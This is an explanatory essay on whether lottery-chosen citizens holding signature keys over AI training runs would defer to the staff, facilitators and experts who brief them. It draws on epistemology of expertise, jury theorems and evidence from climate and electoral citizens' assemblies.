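# Would citizen keyholders over AI training runs defer to the staff and experts who brief them?

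## What citizen keyholders would decide and who would brief them

Developers make a large AI model through a training run, a computing job in which thousands of specialised chips process data for weeks or months. Today the company that owns or rents the chips decides when the run starts. Multiparty control of training runs is a proposal to share that decision. Several people or organisations, called keyholders, would each hold a cryptographic key, and the chips would start work only after enough keyholders had signed.

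Some keyholders could be ordinary citizens, drawn by lottery much as courts draw jurors, with no technical expertise required. They would start out knowing little about AI training and would learn almost everything about a particular run from permanent staff, discussion leaders, invited experts, and the company that wants to train the model. The citizens might therefore just approve a decision that their briefers had in effect already made.

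Deference here means adopting an adviser's conclusion because the adviser holds it, without a check that could have led to a different decision. Keyholders could accept facts from an adviser without deferring, just as a juror who believes the pathologist about the time of death can still vote to acquit. No lottery-chosen panel is known to hold keys over training runs, so the evidence about deference has to come from bodies that resemble such a panel in some respects but not others.

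### How a training run would wait for signatures

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) discussed the idea for about a page in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a long survey of ways to govern AI through its hardware. They called it speculative and thought that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it. Chips with modified hardware and software would start processing a workload only once all the parties had signed it, using an existing tool called a multisignature protocol. To sign a document digitally, a person combines it with a secret key to produce a number. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the secret key was used to sign the document and that nobody has changed it since. As a precedent, Sastry and colleagues cite the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that several authorised people must open together.

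They also recognize that although the arrangement stops a lone actor from doing something with huge consequences for everyone else, it gives enormous power to each party that can refuse. A lower signature threshold (the number of keyholders who must sign) reduces that power. If *k* of *n* keyholders must sign, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to block a run. With nine keyholders, one refusal is enough if all nine must sign, but five are needed if the threshold is five.

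Sastry and colleagues write that anyone with a vote or a veto must know the relevant features of the run to make an informed decision. But some of those details are sensitive for individuals or companies, and even inside AI companies only a select group of employees may have access to them. Someone must therefore choose very carefully what information the keyholders receive. The keyholders can hardly do this themselves, because they would have to see the material to judge whether they should see it.

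Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, may partly solve this problem. Sastry and colleagues want more research on them. A developer might use one to prove that a training run will stay below a certain amount of computing. Keyholders could rely on that fact, but someone would still have to explain to them why it matters and which other facts the developer had left unproved.

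Later proposals have kept the core idea but changed who signs. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, includes it in a proposed agreement among chip-producing states, under which the chips for a frontier run would start only after all parties had approved the workload. Petrie and colleagues would make a chip's operating licence depend on the approval of all, or a majority, of a defined set of governments. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, discusses their version alongside the other two. For use within one country, Sastry and colleagues suggest regulators, independent auditors or an international body as signers. Neither their list nor Petrie's includes ordinary citizens, so lay keyholders are a fairly bold extension of the idea.

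Ansari, who reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms, put the chip-based lock in the lowest of four feasibility classes and reported that nobody had built a prototype as of April 2026. Unsolved problems include how to manage the keys, what happens when a signatory fails to respond, how much delay the signing would add, and how to choose the signatories. The lock could instead be built in software. Discussing a related scheme, Sastry and colleagues note that software can enforce rules across a whole data centre, and that many cloud companies already run something similar. A law requiring operators to wait for signatures could use such software, but this would require trusting the operators.

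Wherever the lock sits, a keyholder signs a string of characters that stands for the workload. Nobody can tell from the string what the run will do, and a lay keyholder would have to take a technician's word that it belongs to the run described in the papers. Checking that the developer then trains what it said it would is a separate problem. Cryptographic proofs of training might solve it, but Ansari judges that they still need basic research.

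### The case for giving citizens a say

Public demand for some say over AI is much easier to document than demand for keys to training runs. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though the wording differed from poll to poll. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) objects that a handful of executives and officials are making the high-stakes decisions in private, without political accountability. Polls can't provide that accountability. *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) says they give only broad indications of how people might judge a particular proposal.

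Several writers favour a citizens' assembly as the remedy, a body of people chosen by lottery who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. (Mini-public is the general name for citizens' assemblies, citizens' juries and similar bodies.) The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Tang argued for one in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), shortly after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both said, in September 2026, that the industry should pace itself. Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which every hunter would rather share a stag than catch a hare alone, but a hunter who doubts the others will settle for the hare. Similarly, they argue, each lab and government would do better in a shared slowdown but races because it doubts the rest. Labs and governments lack assurance that the others would slow down too, and providing it takes verification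 and an observer whom all sides find credible. Evaluators whom the labs engage, and who apply the labs' own thresholds, cannot reassure a rival lab, let alone a rival government.

Landemore and Tang want their assembly to represent humanity's diversity and to be independent of both the labs and national governments. If their reasoning about evaluators also applies to the assembly, formal independence would not be enough, because an assembly that got all its information from the labs would have much the same trouble reassuring a rival.

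Landemore had set out a longer process a month before, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. It starts with an online consultation through the big AI platforms, continues with live deliberation, and ends with local and national assemblies that feed into a global one. It would produce principles with the standing of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce. One Project's *How to Make AI* also calls for a global assembly, and for democratic power over the goals, profits and ownership of AI as well as its rules.

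*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), also by Frazier, gives the clearest account of who would do the briefing. A hundred randomly selected Americans would serve two-year terms and choose three "constitutions", documents setting out the values an AI model should follow. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to adopt one of them. Before their term, members would have a three-month briefing based on material compiled by AI experts in government and industry. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would probably help to compile and vet that material, and it would also analyse the candidate constitutions for the members. Frazier says the Center would not select constitutions, but it would still have a good deal of influence, because it would help decide what members learn first and supply the analysis they use to choose.

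Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, is more sceptical and divides the possible work into four tasks. Citizens are well placed to say what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and to judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are poorly placed to diagnose a technical incident, because that calls for speed and specialised knowledge, and because sharing the details widely could be dangerous. For emergencies, an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do.

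Under these three proposals for assemblies or councils, citizens would not approve individual training runs. Landemore's August plan would produce principles, Frazier's council would choose constitutions, and Xiyue's assembly would set values and review conduct.

Xiyue's division is still useful for keyholders because their decision involves both parts of it. To sign or refuse, a keyholder has to judge how likely the run is to produce something dangerous, which is close to diagnosis, and how much danger is acceptable, which is a matter of values. In an honest division of labour, experts would estimate the likelihood and citizens would decide how much danger to accept. But briefers seldom separate the two. When they call a risk "acceptably low", they make both judgments, and a citizen who adopts the phrase defers to them on the value judgment that citizens were supposed to make.

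### From the developer's file to the vote

In a hypothetical scheme, nine citizens chosen by lottery hold the keys, and five of them must sign before a training run can start. (A real scheme might have them serve alongside regulators or auditors.) For each proposed run, they receive one dossier of evidence and have a few days to decide based on it.

The developer writes the first version of almost everything the keyholders read. It describes the model it wants to train, reports tests on earlier and smaller models, forecasts what the new model will be able to do and lists its precautions. Some of the evidence can come only from the developer. It can influence the decision by choosing which tests to run, what to mark as confidential and when to apply. An application that arrives while a costly data centre stands idle puts pressure on everybody.

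The secretariat is the permanent staff who prepare papers, schedule meetings and draft texts. If the developer's file runs to 600 pages and the secretariat condenses it to 20, most of the nine keyholders, with only a few days available, will read the 20. The staff decide which risk comes first and which goes into an annex, and whether to describe an untested danger as "low" or as "unmeasured". They may also word the question. "Is there sufficient reason to stop this run?" puts the burden of proof on those who want to stop it, while "Has the developer shown that this run is safe?" puts it on the developer. The same nine people with the same evidence could well answer no to both, which would start the run under the first wording and block it under the second. Deciding which questions and options a panel considers, in what order and for how long, is called agenda-setting. Since all nine read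 the same summary, a mistake in it reaches all of them.

Witnesses, who may be experts, stakeholders or people the run might affect, then give evidence in person. They can sway the panel by what they say, but whoever chooses them influences it earlier. Many of the people who understand frontier training best work for the companies that do it, or used to. Choosing witnesses only for technical knowledge will therefore favour these people, even if nobody intends it. Anyone who chooses for balance instead has to judge which disagreements are serious enough to be represented.

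The facilitator has no vote but shapes the discussion by calling on people to speak, deciding when the group has dealt with a question, and often writing the notes the group works from the next morning. If two citizens are uneasy about something they can't put into words, the facilitator can spend half an hour helping them express it or move on to the next item. In many deliberative processes, an outside organisation does this work. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) compares such providers to the vendors of election systems. The comparison is only partly apt because, unlike a voting machine, a facilitator takes part in the conversation.

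Only the nine keyholders can vote, but the earlier steps influence how they vote. If four favor the run and five oppose it, an adviser who wants it to go ahead needs to change only one keyholder's mind. If the rule simply requires five signatures, a keyholder who is ill or unreachable counts as a refusal, but whoever writes the rules on substitutes and deadlines can change that.

### What an ordinary assembly has that the nine would lack

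An ordinary citizens' assembly has weeks or months, discusses broad policy, and usually only advises. Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale of how much power a democratic process gives citizens. At level 1, the process informs an authority, which remains free to decide as it likes. At level 2, it produces a specific decision that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it. At level 3, the decision is binding. At level 4, the process also starts automatically whenever some condition is met, and at level 5, citizens control how and when such processes run.

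Most assemblies are at level 1. The nine keyholders would be at level 4, because they would receive a dossier for every application above a certain size, and their vote would be binding. They would not reach level 5, because someone else would still appoint the secretariat, hire the facilitators and write the procedures. The nine could therefore have the final vote on the world's largest AI projects but no say over who briefs them. Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving up the scale while participants remain uninformed can bind everyone to a badly made decision.

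The shortage of time probably makes deference more likely. Frazier would give his council three months of instruction before it chose anything, while the nine get a few days per dossier. The kind of question also makes deference more likely. People can draw on what they know of their own work, families and towns to decide what AI should be for, but most know nothing they could set against a developer's forecast of a model's abilities. Serving over many dossiers would make deference less likely, since keyholders who stayed for a year or two could see which reassurances had held up. They would also get used to their secretariat, which could make them quicker to notice its habits or just more comfortable with them.

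One fairly close precedent dates from 1976, when Cambridge, Massachusetts, was in uproar over whether Harvard should build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, the splicing of genetic material from one species into another. According to Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026), the city convened a board of residents, including a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. After months of hearings, the board allowed the research with safeguards strikingly similar to those scientists had recommended after their own conference at Asilomar the year before.

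Observer presents this as a vindication of public trust, and it may be, but the outcome would have been the same if the residents had simply adopted the scientists' view. Independent judgement is more plausible because the board had months and could hear scientists contradict each other in public, with some demonstrating the safety of their work in farmers' markets and others warning of the dangers. Nine keyholders with a confidential dossier and a few days would have neither advantage. But the match between the board's safeguards and the experts' advice can't show whether the Cambridge residents deferred, because we would also need to know whether anything they heard could have led them to a different answer.

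## Why shared advice weakens a system of many keys

The Cambridge residents certainly learned from the scientists, and the scientists probably influenced them. Neither is a fault in a lay panel. Deference and capture are different from learning and influence, and from each other.

Suppose an engineer tells a keyholder that an earlier model helped testers plan a cyberattack in 3 of 100 attempts, and adds that the new run is safe to start. The keyholder learns from the engineer by taking in the figure, which could equally support a refusal. The engineer influences the keyholder if the briefing changes the vote, and this can happen through good arguments that the keyholder has understood and tested. The keyholder defers if they conclude that the run is safe just because the engineer thinks so. A captured panel would regularly serve the developer's interests because it had come to depend on the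 developer or identify with it. Keyholders can defer to an honest adviser without being captured, and a developer could capture keyholders who understand the file well, for example by offering them jobs.

Deference here has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech: accepting advice without making any check that could have changed the decision. A keyholder who looks up the engineer's last 20 forecasts, finds that most came true and then accepts the next one has not deferred, provided that a poor record would have changed the vote. But someone who asks ten searching questions and would have signed whatever the answers were has deferred. Each key is supposed to add another chance to stop a dangerous proposal, which it can't do if the keyholder was certain to follow the engineer's conclusion.

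### When deferring is rational

Keyholders would often be right to defer, even in the narrow sense. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, notes that people believe countless things without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He considers it rational for a layperson to believe something because they have good reasons to think an expert has good reasons for it, even if the layperson could not carry out the research, judge its quality or perhaps even understand it. Otherwise, he argues, people would become less rational as their society learned more.

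Hardwig then draws a stronger conclusion, that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational because it replaces a trained judgement with a crude one. In his view, a patient whose doctors disagree should not read up on the illness and diagnose himself. Laypeople may raise objections, but they have to let the expert decide whether those objections are good, even when they still seem good to the layperson. Experts are in the same position outside their specialities. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Probably no single engineer could vouch for everything in a training dossier either.

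Hardwig allows that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He thinks these suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments directly. When experts disagree, the layperson must either suspend belief or form one on a basis that Hardwig admits is nonrational. Both situations are likely to arise with training runs, since the developer's engineers have an interest in the outcome and specialists disagree about what new models might do. His argument also covers only claims for which there can be evidence, so it gives keyholders no reason to defer on whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious harm is worth taking.

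Even rational deference has a drawback. Willard (1990), in *Authority*, argues that deferring to experts tends to close off debate, but he doesn't think the solution is to demand that individuals master complex fields.

*Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (Christiano, 2012) makes a political version of the case for relying on experts. Christiano argues that citizens should choose a society's basic aims and the trade-offs among them, while experts and officials work out the means. People learn their own values and interests through everyday life, and if they really control the aims, they largely control the society. This resembles Xiyue's division of tasks, but Christiano also asks how citizens could know that the experts are serving those aims competently.

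He answers with four mechanisms. Solidarity gives experts and citizens who share a background or political aims a reason to trust each other. Overlapping understanding lets knowledge pass from an economist to a policy analyst, then to a politician or journalist, and finally to a citizen, with each person able to follow and partly check the one before. Competition gives rival parties and their experts a motive to point out each other's mistakes. Sanctions, such as a damaged reputation or the loss of an advisory role, penalize mistakes. Where these work well, the expert community filters out badly supported theories, and a layperson can reasonably rely on one that remains without knowing why it is better than those rejected.

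Christiano is writing about whole democracies, with parties, interest groups and a press, and keyholders reading a confidential dossier would have much less of this. Few people could see the evidence, so the chain of understanding would be short. A rival expert could not expose a mistake in a file she had never seen, so the briefer's reputation would not suffer for it. Christiano also warns that experts in a field funded by a single group tend to reflect that group's interests. His argument therefore supports deference by keyholders only if the scheme builds substitutes for what an open society provides.

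### Choosing between experts who disagree

Hardwig leaves laypeople with little to go on when experts disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful. He considers a novice who has no opinion on a subject that would help in choosing between two rival experts. The novice can still consider the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree, and the two experts' qualifications and ratings, interests, and track records.

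The arguments are hard for keyholders to use because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that people outside the field cannot tell whether they are true. But a novice can sometimes judge how the experts respond to each other. An expert who answers every point probably knows more than an opponent who answers none. Opposing advocates could give keyholders this sort of evidence, though Goldman warns that a quick, polished performance may only show good coaching.

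Interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Some of the gap could come from companies funding studies of their more promising drugs, rather than from bias. Even so, a keyholder would have good reason to ask who paid for a reassuring test.

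Goldman thinks experts' past performance may be the best evidence of whether to trust them. Hardly anyone can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see who was right. Similarly, once a model exists, people can test a developer's forecast that it would lack some dangerous ability. Long-serving keyholders could track how accurate these forecasts were, but only for the runs they approved, because forecasts about blocked runs go untested. Accuracy on ordinary forecasts would also be weak evidence of accuracy about rare disasters.

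Goldman uses probability theory to show that the number of experts who agree can be misleading. Suppose an expert is four times as likely to call a run dangerous when it is dangerous as when it is safe. A keyholder who starts at even odds should put the chance of danger at 80% after hearing the expert's warning. If a second expert of the same quality independently reaches the same view, the chance should rise to about 94%. But if the second expert only repeats the first, it should stay at 80%, no matter how many others do the same.

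The follower doesn't have to be completely slavish for this to happen. Let *X* and *Y* be the two experts and *H* the claim that the run is dangerous. When *X* already believes *H*, *Y*'s agreement adds evidence only if

*P*(*Y* believes *H* | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is true) > *P*(*Y* believes *H* | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is false).

If *Y* goes along with *X* 80% of the time whether *X* is right or wrong, *Y*'s agreement is no evidence that *X* is right. It can become evidence if *Y* investigates separately, or listens to *X*'s reasons and looks for objections that *X* has missed. The same is true when *X* is a briefer and *Y* a keyholder, which is why the definition of deference depends on whether the keyholder checks the briefer's conclusion. A useful check makes the keyholder more likely to accept that conclusion when it is right than when it is wrong.

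Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, denies that Goldman's principle holds in general and argues that the formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement does seem to be evidence in some cases. If she picked her guru after comparing several rivals, for example, her choice is some evidence about the guru. But nine keyholders who all received the same secretariat on their first day would not have made such a comparison.

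### Lafont's objection to panels that decide

Citizens on a panel might defer to experts, but the political philosopher Cristina Lafont worries about everyone outside the panel, who would have to defer to its members. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), she argues that the political system as a whole would become less legitimate if mini-publics (citizen panels chosen by lottery) had the power to decide. In her view, those who make a binding decision owe a justification to the people who must live with it. A panel may begin as a fair sample of the public, but its members change their minds as they learn things the rest of the public does not. If the panel's decision binds everyone, the rest have to accept it blindly. Lafont would rather use mini-publics to start and inform a wider public debate.

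Her objection creates a dilemma for lay keyholders. The more they learn about AI training, the less their views will resemble those of the public they were drawn from, but if they learn very little, they will probably defer to their briefers. The public would then defer to nine people who defer to a secretariat, which might itself rely on the developer.

Lafont also sets out the case for binding panels, noting that if voters must approve a panel's recommendation without knowing its reasons, their uninformed opinions decide the matter and the benefit of the panel disappears. Defenders of binding panels add that informed citizens are still ordinary citizens, just like people who take classes or join reading groups, and that panel members go back to their usual lives afterwards. Accountability doesn't always require elections either. Athens chose many magistrates by lot, monitored them constantly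 and made them account for their conduct when their terms ended. A modern panel could explain its decisions publicly and answer questions about them.

This last reply works well for a panel on a subject like electoral reform, which can publish everything it heard. Keyholders with a confidential dossier could publish only part of their reasons, so Lafont's objection keeps some of its force. It has less force if we compare the keyholders with the present arrangement, because the nine citizens would be taking power from company executives, not voters. The objection would be stronger if the alternative were a parliament ready to decide on each run itself.

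### What nine keys can do that one cannot

Requiring several signatures stops any one person from starting a run alone, whether out of recklessness or because somebody has bribed or threatened them. A shared briefing doesn't remove this protection, because if five signatures are required, someone would still have to bribe or threaten five people. The requirement is also meant to catch mistakes, which works only if the keyholders are unlikely to all make the same one.

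The usual mathematical argument for relying on many judges is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number *n* of people decide by majority vote between two options, one of which is right. Each person picks the right one with probability *p*, and their votes are independent. The probability that the majority is right is then

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

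where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from *n*. If *p* is above one half but below 1, a majority of three or more is more likely to be right than any single member, and as the group grows the probability approaches 1. If *p* is below one half, it approaches 0.

Keyholders are independent here if, when a run is dangerous, the chance that one misses the danger is the same whether or not another missed it. A shared briefing breaks this independence because, if one keyholder missed the danger, the briefing may well have hidden it, and then the others probably missed it too.

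In an invented example, nine keyholders consider a dangerous run, and five refusals are enough to block it. Each keyholder has a 0.7 probability of recognising the danger. If they judge independently, the formula gives a 0.90 probability that they block the run.

Now suppose they all rely on one briefing, which misleads them with probability 0.2. Each keyholder recognises the danger with probability 0.1 if the briefing is misleading and 0.85 if it is sound. The average keyholder is as accurate as before, because 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.7, but the panel is less accurate. It blocks the run with probability 0.994 after a sound briefing and 0.001 after a misleading one. Weighting these by 0.8 and 0.2 gives an overall probability of about 0.80.

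| Number of keyholders, deciding by majority | Probability of blocking if they judge independently | Probability of blocking if they share the briefing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 99 | above 0.9999 | 0.80 |

Increasing the panel from nine keyholders to 99 almost eliminates failures when keyholders judge independently, but hardly changes the failure rate when they share a briefing. With nine keyholders and a shared briefing, about 98% of failures already occur when the briefing is misleading. Each added keyholder is then also very likely to be wrong, so a larger panel makes a wrong majority more certain.

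Later work on the theorem fits this pattern. In 1992, the political economist Krishna Ladha showed that a majority can still do better than its average member when votes are correlated, as long as the average correlation is low enough. In the example, the correlation between any two keyholders' votes is about 0.43, and the panel's accuracy is still 0.80, compared with 0.70 for a single keyholder. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2013), Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann accounted for the evidence and other causes that voters share, and concluded that large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible. For the keyholders, the ceiling on accuracy is 0.80, the probability that the briefing does not mislead them.

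Improving the briefing raises that ceiling. If the chance of a misleading briefing fell from 0.2 to 0.1 and nothing else changed, the nine would block the dangerous run with a probability of about 0.90, roughly what they achieved by judging independently. Giving some of them another source also helps, but only modestly. If five keyholders judged independently with accuracy 0.7 while the other four kept the shared briefing, that probability would be about 0.83. A misleading briefing would still make four of the nine very unlikely to refuse, so blocking the run would require all five others to refuse, unless one of the four noticed the danger anyway.

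Letting a single refusal block a run could stop more dangerous runs, but it would also block many more safe ones. Under this rule, the nine keyholders would stop the dangerous run with probability 0.92 despite the shared briefing, because there is a 61% chance that at least one of them sees through a misleading briefing. More keyholders would raise that chance further. But if each of the nine also had an independent 10% chance of refusing a safe run, the rule would block 61% of safe runs. The claim that extra keyholders can't make up for a misleading shared briefing therefore applies to majority rule and similar thresholds, but not to a rule that lets one person block a run.

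The model leaves out discussion, which could change the result in either direction. The one keyholder who notices a problem might persuade four others, and the panel would then do much better than 0.80, or the other eight might talk her out of it. *A systemic approach to deliberative democracy* (Mansbridge et al., 2012) describes a similar danger for whole political systems. When institutions become too tightly coupled, they can no longer correct one another's failures, and the result resembles groupthink on a large scale. Nine keyholders, one secretariat and one developer's file would be a tightly coupled system unless somebody in it had other information.

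### What partial deference leaves to the keyholders

Jury theorems assume that one answer is correct, but the question of how much danger to accept has no single correct answer. Keyholders who defer to the experts on the size of a risk could still decide for themselves whether to accept it, provided the estimate comes without a recommendation. If the experts put the chance of serious harm at 2%, a keyholder can believe the estimate and still refuse, because the promised benefits seem too small or because the people who would bear the risk are not the ones who would profit. A wrong estimate would still distort the decision, but the keyholder would at least have made the value judgement independently.

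Lay keyholders could also contribute some facts. Christiano points out that ordinary people's experience can reveal problems experts have overlooked and provide evidence against their theories. For example, a hospital nurse might know that the emergency procedure in a developer's safety plan would fail on a night shift.

Some abuses are obvious without expertise. If a government wanted to train a model to identify and track its political opponents, or if the dossier left out a safety test that the rules require, keyholders could refuse without relying on anyone's technical advice. Their judgements would then be much closer to independent, and having nine keyholders would help in the way Condorcet described. Some applicants might not apply because they would expect a refusal. But this protects only against abuses that show in the papers, and a developer with something to hide would presumably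 describe the run in harmless terms.

Even keyholders who had deferred almost completely could publish their votes, their reasons, and the forecasts and advisers they had relied on. Outside experts could then look for mistakes, which would restore some of the competition and sanctions that Christiano considers necessary. Later keyholders would also have the track records that Goldman recommends. Confidential passages could stay sealed for a few years, although any mistakes in them would then come to light too late to stop the run.

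## How the secretariat and facilitators shape a panel's decision

An accurate briefing can still mislead keyholders, because someone also decides which question they answer, which options they may choose, whom they hear and how long they get. On most citizens' panels, the organisers decide these things. Lang (2008), in *Agenda-setting in deliberative forums*, describes three ways such choices can change a result. An agenda may keep a problem from coming up. It may leave out a course of action, as when residents have to close a city budget gap through cuts and may not consider higher taxes. The method of deciding may also bias the outcome. Groups that have to reach consensus sometimes suppress a serious conflict, while groups that decide by plurality vote disregard some people's preferences.

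Most of the evidence comes from citizens' assemblies that advised on voting systems or environmental policy. Their staff had nearly all the powers a keyholder secretariat would have, but they worked largely in public and with more time. The cases are therefore a good guide to how staff can shape a panel's work, but only a rough guide to how much staff would influence a vote on a training run.

### The question and the options

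Climate Assembly UK's 108 members, chosen by lottery, met over six weekends between January and May 2020. Six House of Commons committees asked them how the UK should meet its target of net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. The target was already law, so the members were not deciding whether 2050 was the right date. The committees also listed the topics they wanted covered and those to drop if time ran short, including freight transport and emissions from making goods abroad for Britain.

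For *The Scope of Climate Assemblies*, Elstub, Carrick and colleagues (2021) surveyed 99 members of the assembly at the start and end of each weekend, questioned 21 of the 48 expert witnesses afterwards, interviewed 28 members and 16 MPs and officials, and observed the sessions in person or from recordings. They found that some members wanted to know why nobody was telling them about freight or tidal power. The lead facilitators often blamed a lack of time. Time was short, but the committees had decided beforehand that freight would be among the first topics cut.

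Keyholders would answer the same question about every run, so a legislature could permanently fix its wording, and with it the burden of proof. But the secretariat would still word the smaller questions that come up during deliberations, and these can contain assumptions too. For example, asking "Which safeguards should apply to this run?" in a session presupposes that the run will start.

The staff also influence which options members can choose from. On the assembly's third weekend, its expert leads, the specialists who oversaw the content, gave members ready-made "future scenarios" to vote on. The three scenarios about what people buy placed different emphases on efficiency, on repairing and sharing, and on using less. Some members were unhappy that the experts had written the scenarios. One refused to take part in the first vote and explained to the researchers, "I didn't own what was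 being asked of me."

One abstention among 108 people made little difference. Among nine keyholders, an abstention counts as a refusal, so anyone who objects to the options has much more leverage. But the options can also change several keyholders' votes at once.

Suppose a developer has not finished one of its safety tests. Three of the nine keyholders want the run to start under certain conditions. Four would rather postpone it until the test is complete, but would prefer a conditional start to a refusal. The other two want to refuse. If the ballot offers only "approve with conditions" and "refuse", seven keyholders sign and the run starts. If it also offers "postpone", only three sign and the run waits, even though every keyholder's preferences are the same.

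The effect of leaving "postpone" off the ballot depends on whether a refusal is final. If the developer can apply again next month, the four keyholders who wanted a postponement can get one by refusing. If a refusal is final, or the keyholders believe it is, leaving the option out gets the developer four more signatures.

Finland's government controlled the options more tightly, asking its climate assembly to appraise 14 policy proposals that the government had written, according to Pfeffer (2024), in *Setting the agenda for climate assemblies*. Pfeffer interviewed 14 people who had commissioned, organised, advised or studied such assemblies, and drew on their answers to write ten principles for choosing an agenda. The interviewees broadly wanted members to have enough time for each proposal, an issue that involves a real trade-off, and room to add to the agenda. They stressed that citizens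 should always feel that the process and its recommendations are their own.

The experts agreed less about how narrow the agenda should be. A narrow agenda appeals to people who believe the government wants to act, because it gives members time to think through each proposal and gives officials something they can use. People who see the government as the obstacle tend to prefer an open agenda, because it lets members raise issues officials would rather avoid. Most of the 14 experts leaned towards supporting the existing system, and only two leaned mainly towards disrupting it. Pfeffer says the study collected experts' beliefs about what works and did not test them.

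The keyholders' agenda would be very narrow, since they would only approve or refuse one run. They could examine that run in as much depth as a few days allow. But a keyholder who accepted each run individually and was alarmed by the overall pace of runs would have no opportunity to say so unless the secretariat put that question on the agenda.

### Whom the panel hears, and for how long

The organisers of Climate Assembly UK chose the expert leads, with Parliament's approval. The leads then drafted the programme, including who would speak and what they should cover. A panel of 12 academics guided them, and 19 people from business, government and charities commented on the drafts. Elstub and Khoban, in *Citizens' assemblies*, a review of the main criticisms of the format, consider such oversight essential but not enough to prevent manipulation. They think a board drawn from established organisations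 can reproduce the balance of power that exists outside the assembly.

Involve, which ran the assembly, rejects the charge that those in power rig the agenda. According to its short reply, *Myth*, the advisers come from all sides of the debate, independent specialists check that the group is balanced, and members can see all the evidence online and ask for more. This is a reasonable answer for an assembly on climate policy, but it would be weaker for keyholders, because outsiders could not check their confidential dossiers. Even in the British case, one witness thought members should have had more time and more ability to call additional speakers.

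Organisers can also use their discretion to widen the range of voices. In *Reflections from the Chair*, the science communicator who chaired Ireland's assembly on biodiversity loss describes travelling with the secretariat to the country's largest agricultural show to invite farm groups to speak. All the national farming associations ended up presenting to the members and answering their questions. A keyholder secretariat could similarly seek out a hospital or a water company that would suffer if someone used the finished model for cyberattacks. No developer is likely to suggest them. (How far witnesses then change minds is a separate matter, for which there is better evidence.)

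Limited time also shapes a panel's decision, though it is easier to overlook than the choice of speakers. To get through its topics, Climate Assembly UK divided its members at random into three groups for most of the second weekend and all of the third. One group dealt with travel, another with the home, and the third with shopping, food, farming and land use. Members could not switch groups, and they learned about the other groups' work through short presentations. For some recommendations, only the group that had studied the topic voted. An organiser defended this to researchers by saying that people who hadn't heard the evidence could not cast an informed vote.

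In surveys after the first weekend, when the whole assembly chose general principles, about 77% of members said they had influenced the decisions quite a lot or very much. That figure fell to 29% after the third weekend and rose only to 33% for the final online weekends. Agreement with the decisions fell much less, from 82% after the first weekend to 73% after the third, and the drop was not statistically significant.

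Members thus kept agreeing with decisions that far fewer of them felt they had shaped. Deference could explain this, but so could other factors. The first weekend dealt with broad principles, on which almost anyone can feel they have had a say, while the third dealt with particular policies. Members could also have agreed with the policies because the evidence for them was good. Elstub and colleagues attribute much of the change to splitting the assembly, though they could not isolate that effect without an undivided assembly for comparison.

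Any secretariat that had to get nine people through 600 pages in a few days would be tempted to divide the work. Three keyholders might study the risk of cyberattacks, three the risk of biological weapons, and three the developer's security. Each would then know one part well and rely on colleagues and staff for the rest. If the cyber chapter revealed a serious danger, only three keyholders could notice it. Blocking the run takes five, so even if all three saw the danger, they would have to persuade two people who hadn't read the chapter.

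Long sessions can wear panel members down. One member of the British assembly described the amount of information as exhausting, and observers noticed that members became less engaged during the long sessions. Many members were not used to full days of meetings. An exhausted keyholder is probably more inclined to accept the summary, and whoever draws up the timetable decides whether the hardest question comes early or late in the day.

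### What happened with more time in British Columbia

In 2004, British Columbia gave 160 citizens chosen by lottery much longer to consider a far narrower subject: whether the Canadian province should change how it turns votes into seats. They spent several months learning and holding public hearings, and then deliberated. For *But Is It for Real* (2007), Lang attended all but one of the weekend meetings and about a fifth of the 50 public hearings, and interviewed the staff and roughly a third of the members.

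The province tried to keep politicians away from the work. An all-party committee of the legislature had to approve the senior staff, and the Premier reportedly gave his own party strict instructions not to interfere. The staff were much closer to the members. Two political scientists from the University of British Columbia wrote and taught the course on electoral systems, and graduate students in political science ran the small-group discussions.

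Several expert panels in Canada had favoured a mixed system, in which voters elect local representatives and extra seats from party lists make the overall result more proportional. The members instead chose the single transferable vote, in which voters rank individual candidates and each district elects several of them. Their choice unpleasantly surprised many politicians, who thought the new system was designed to weaken parties. In the referendum that followed, 57.3% of voters supported the change, just short of the 60% it needed.

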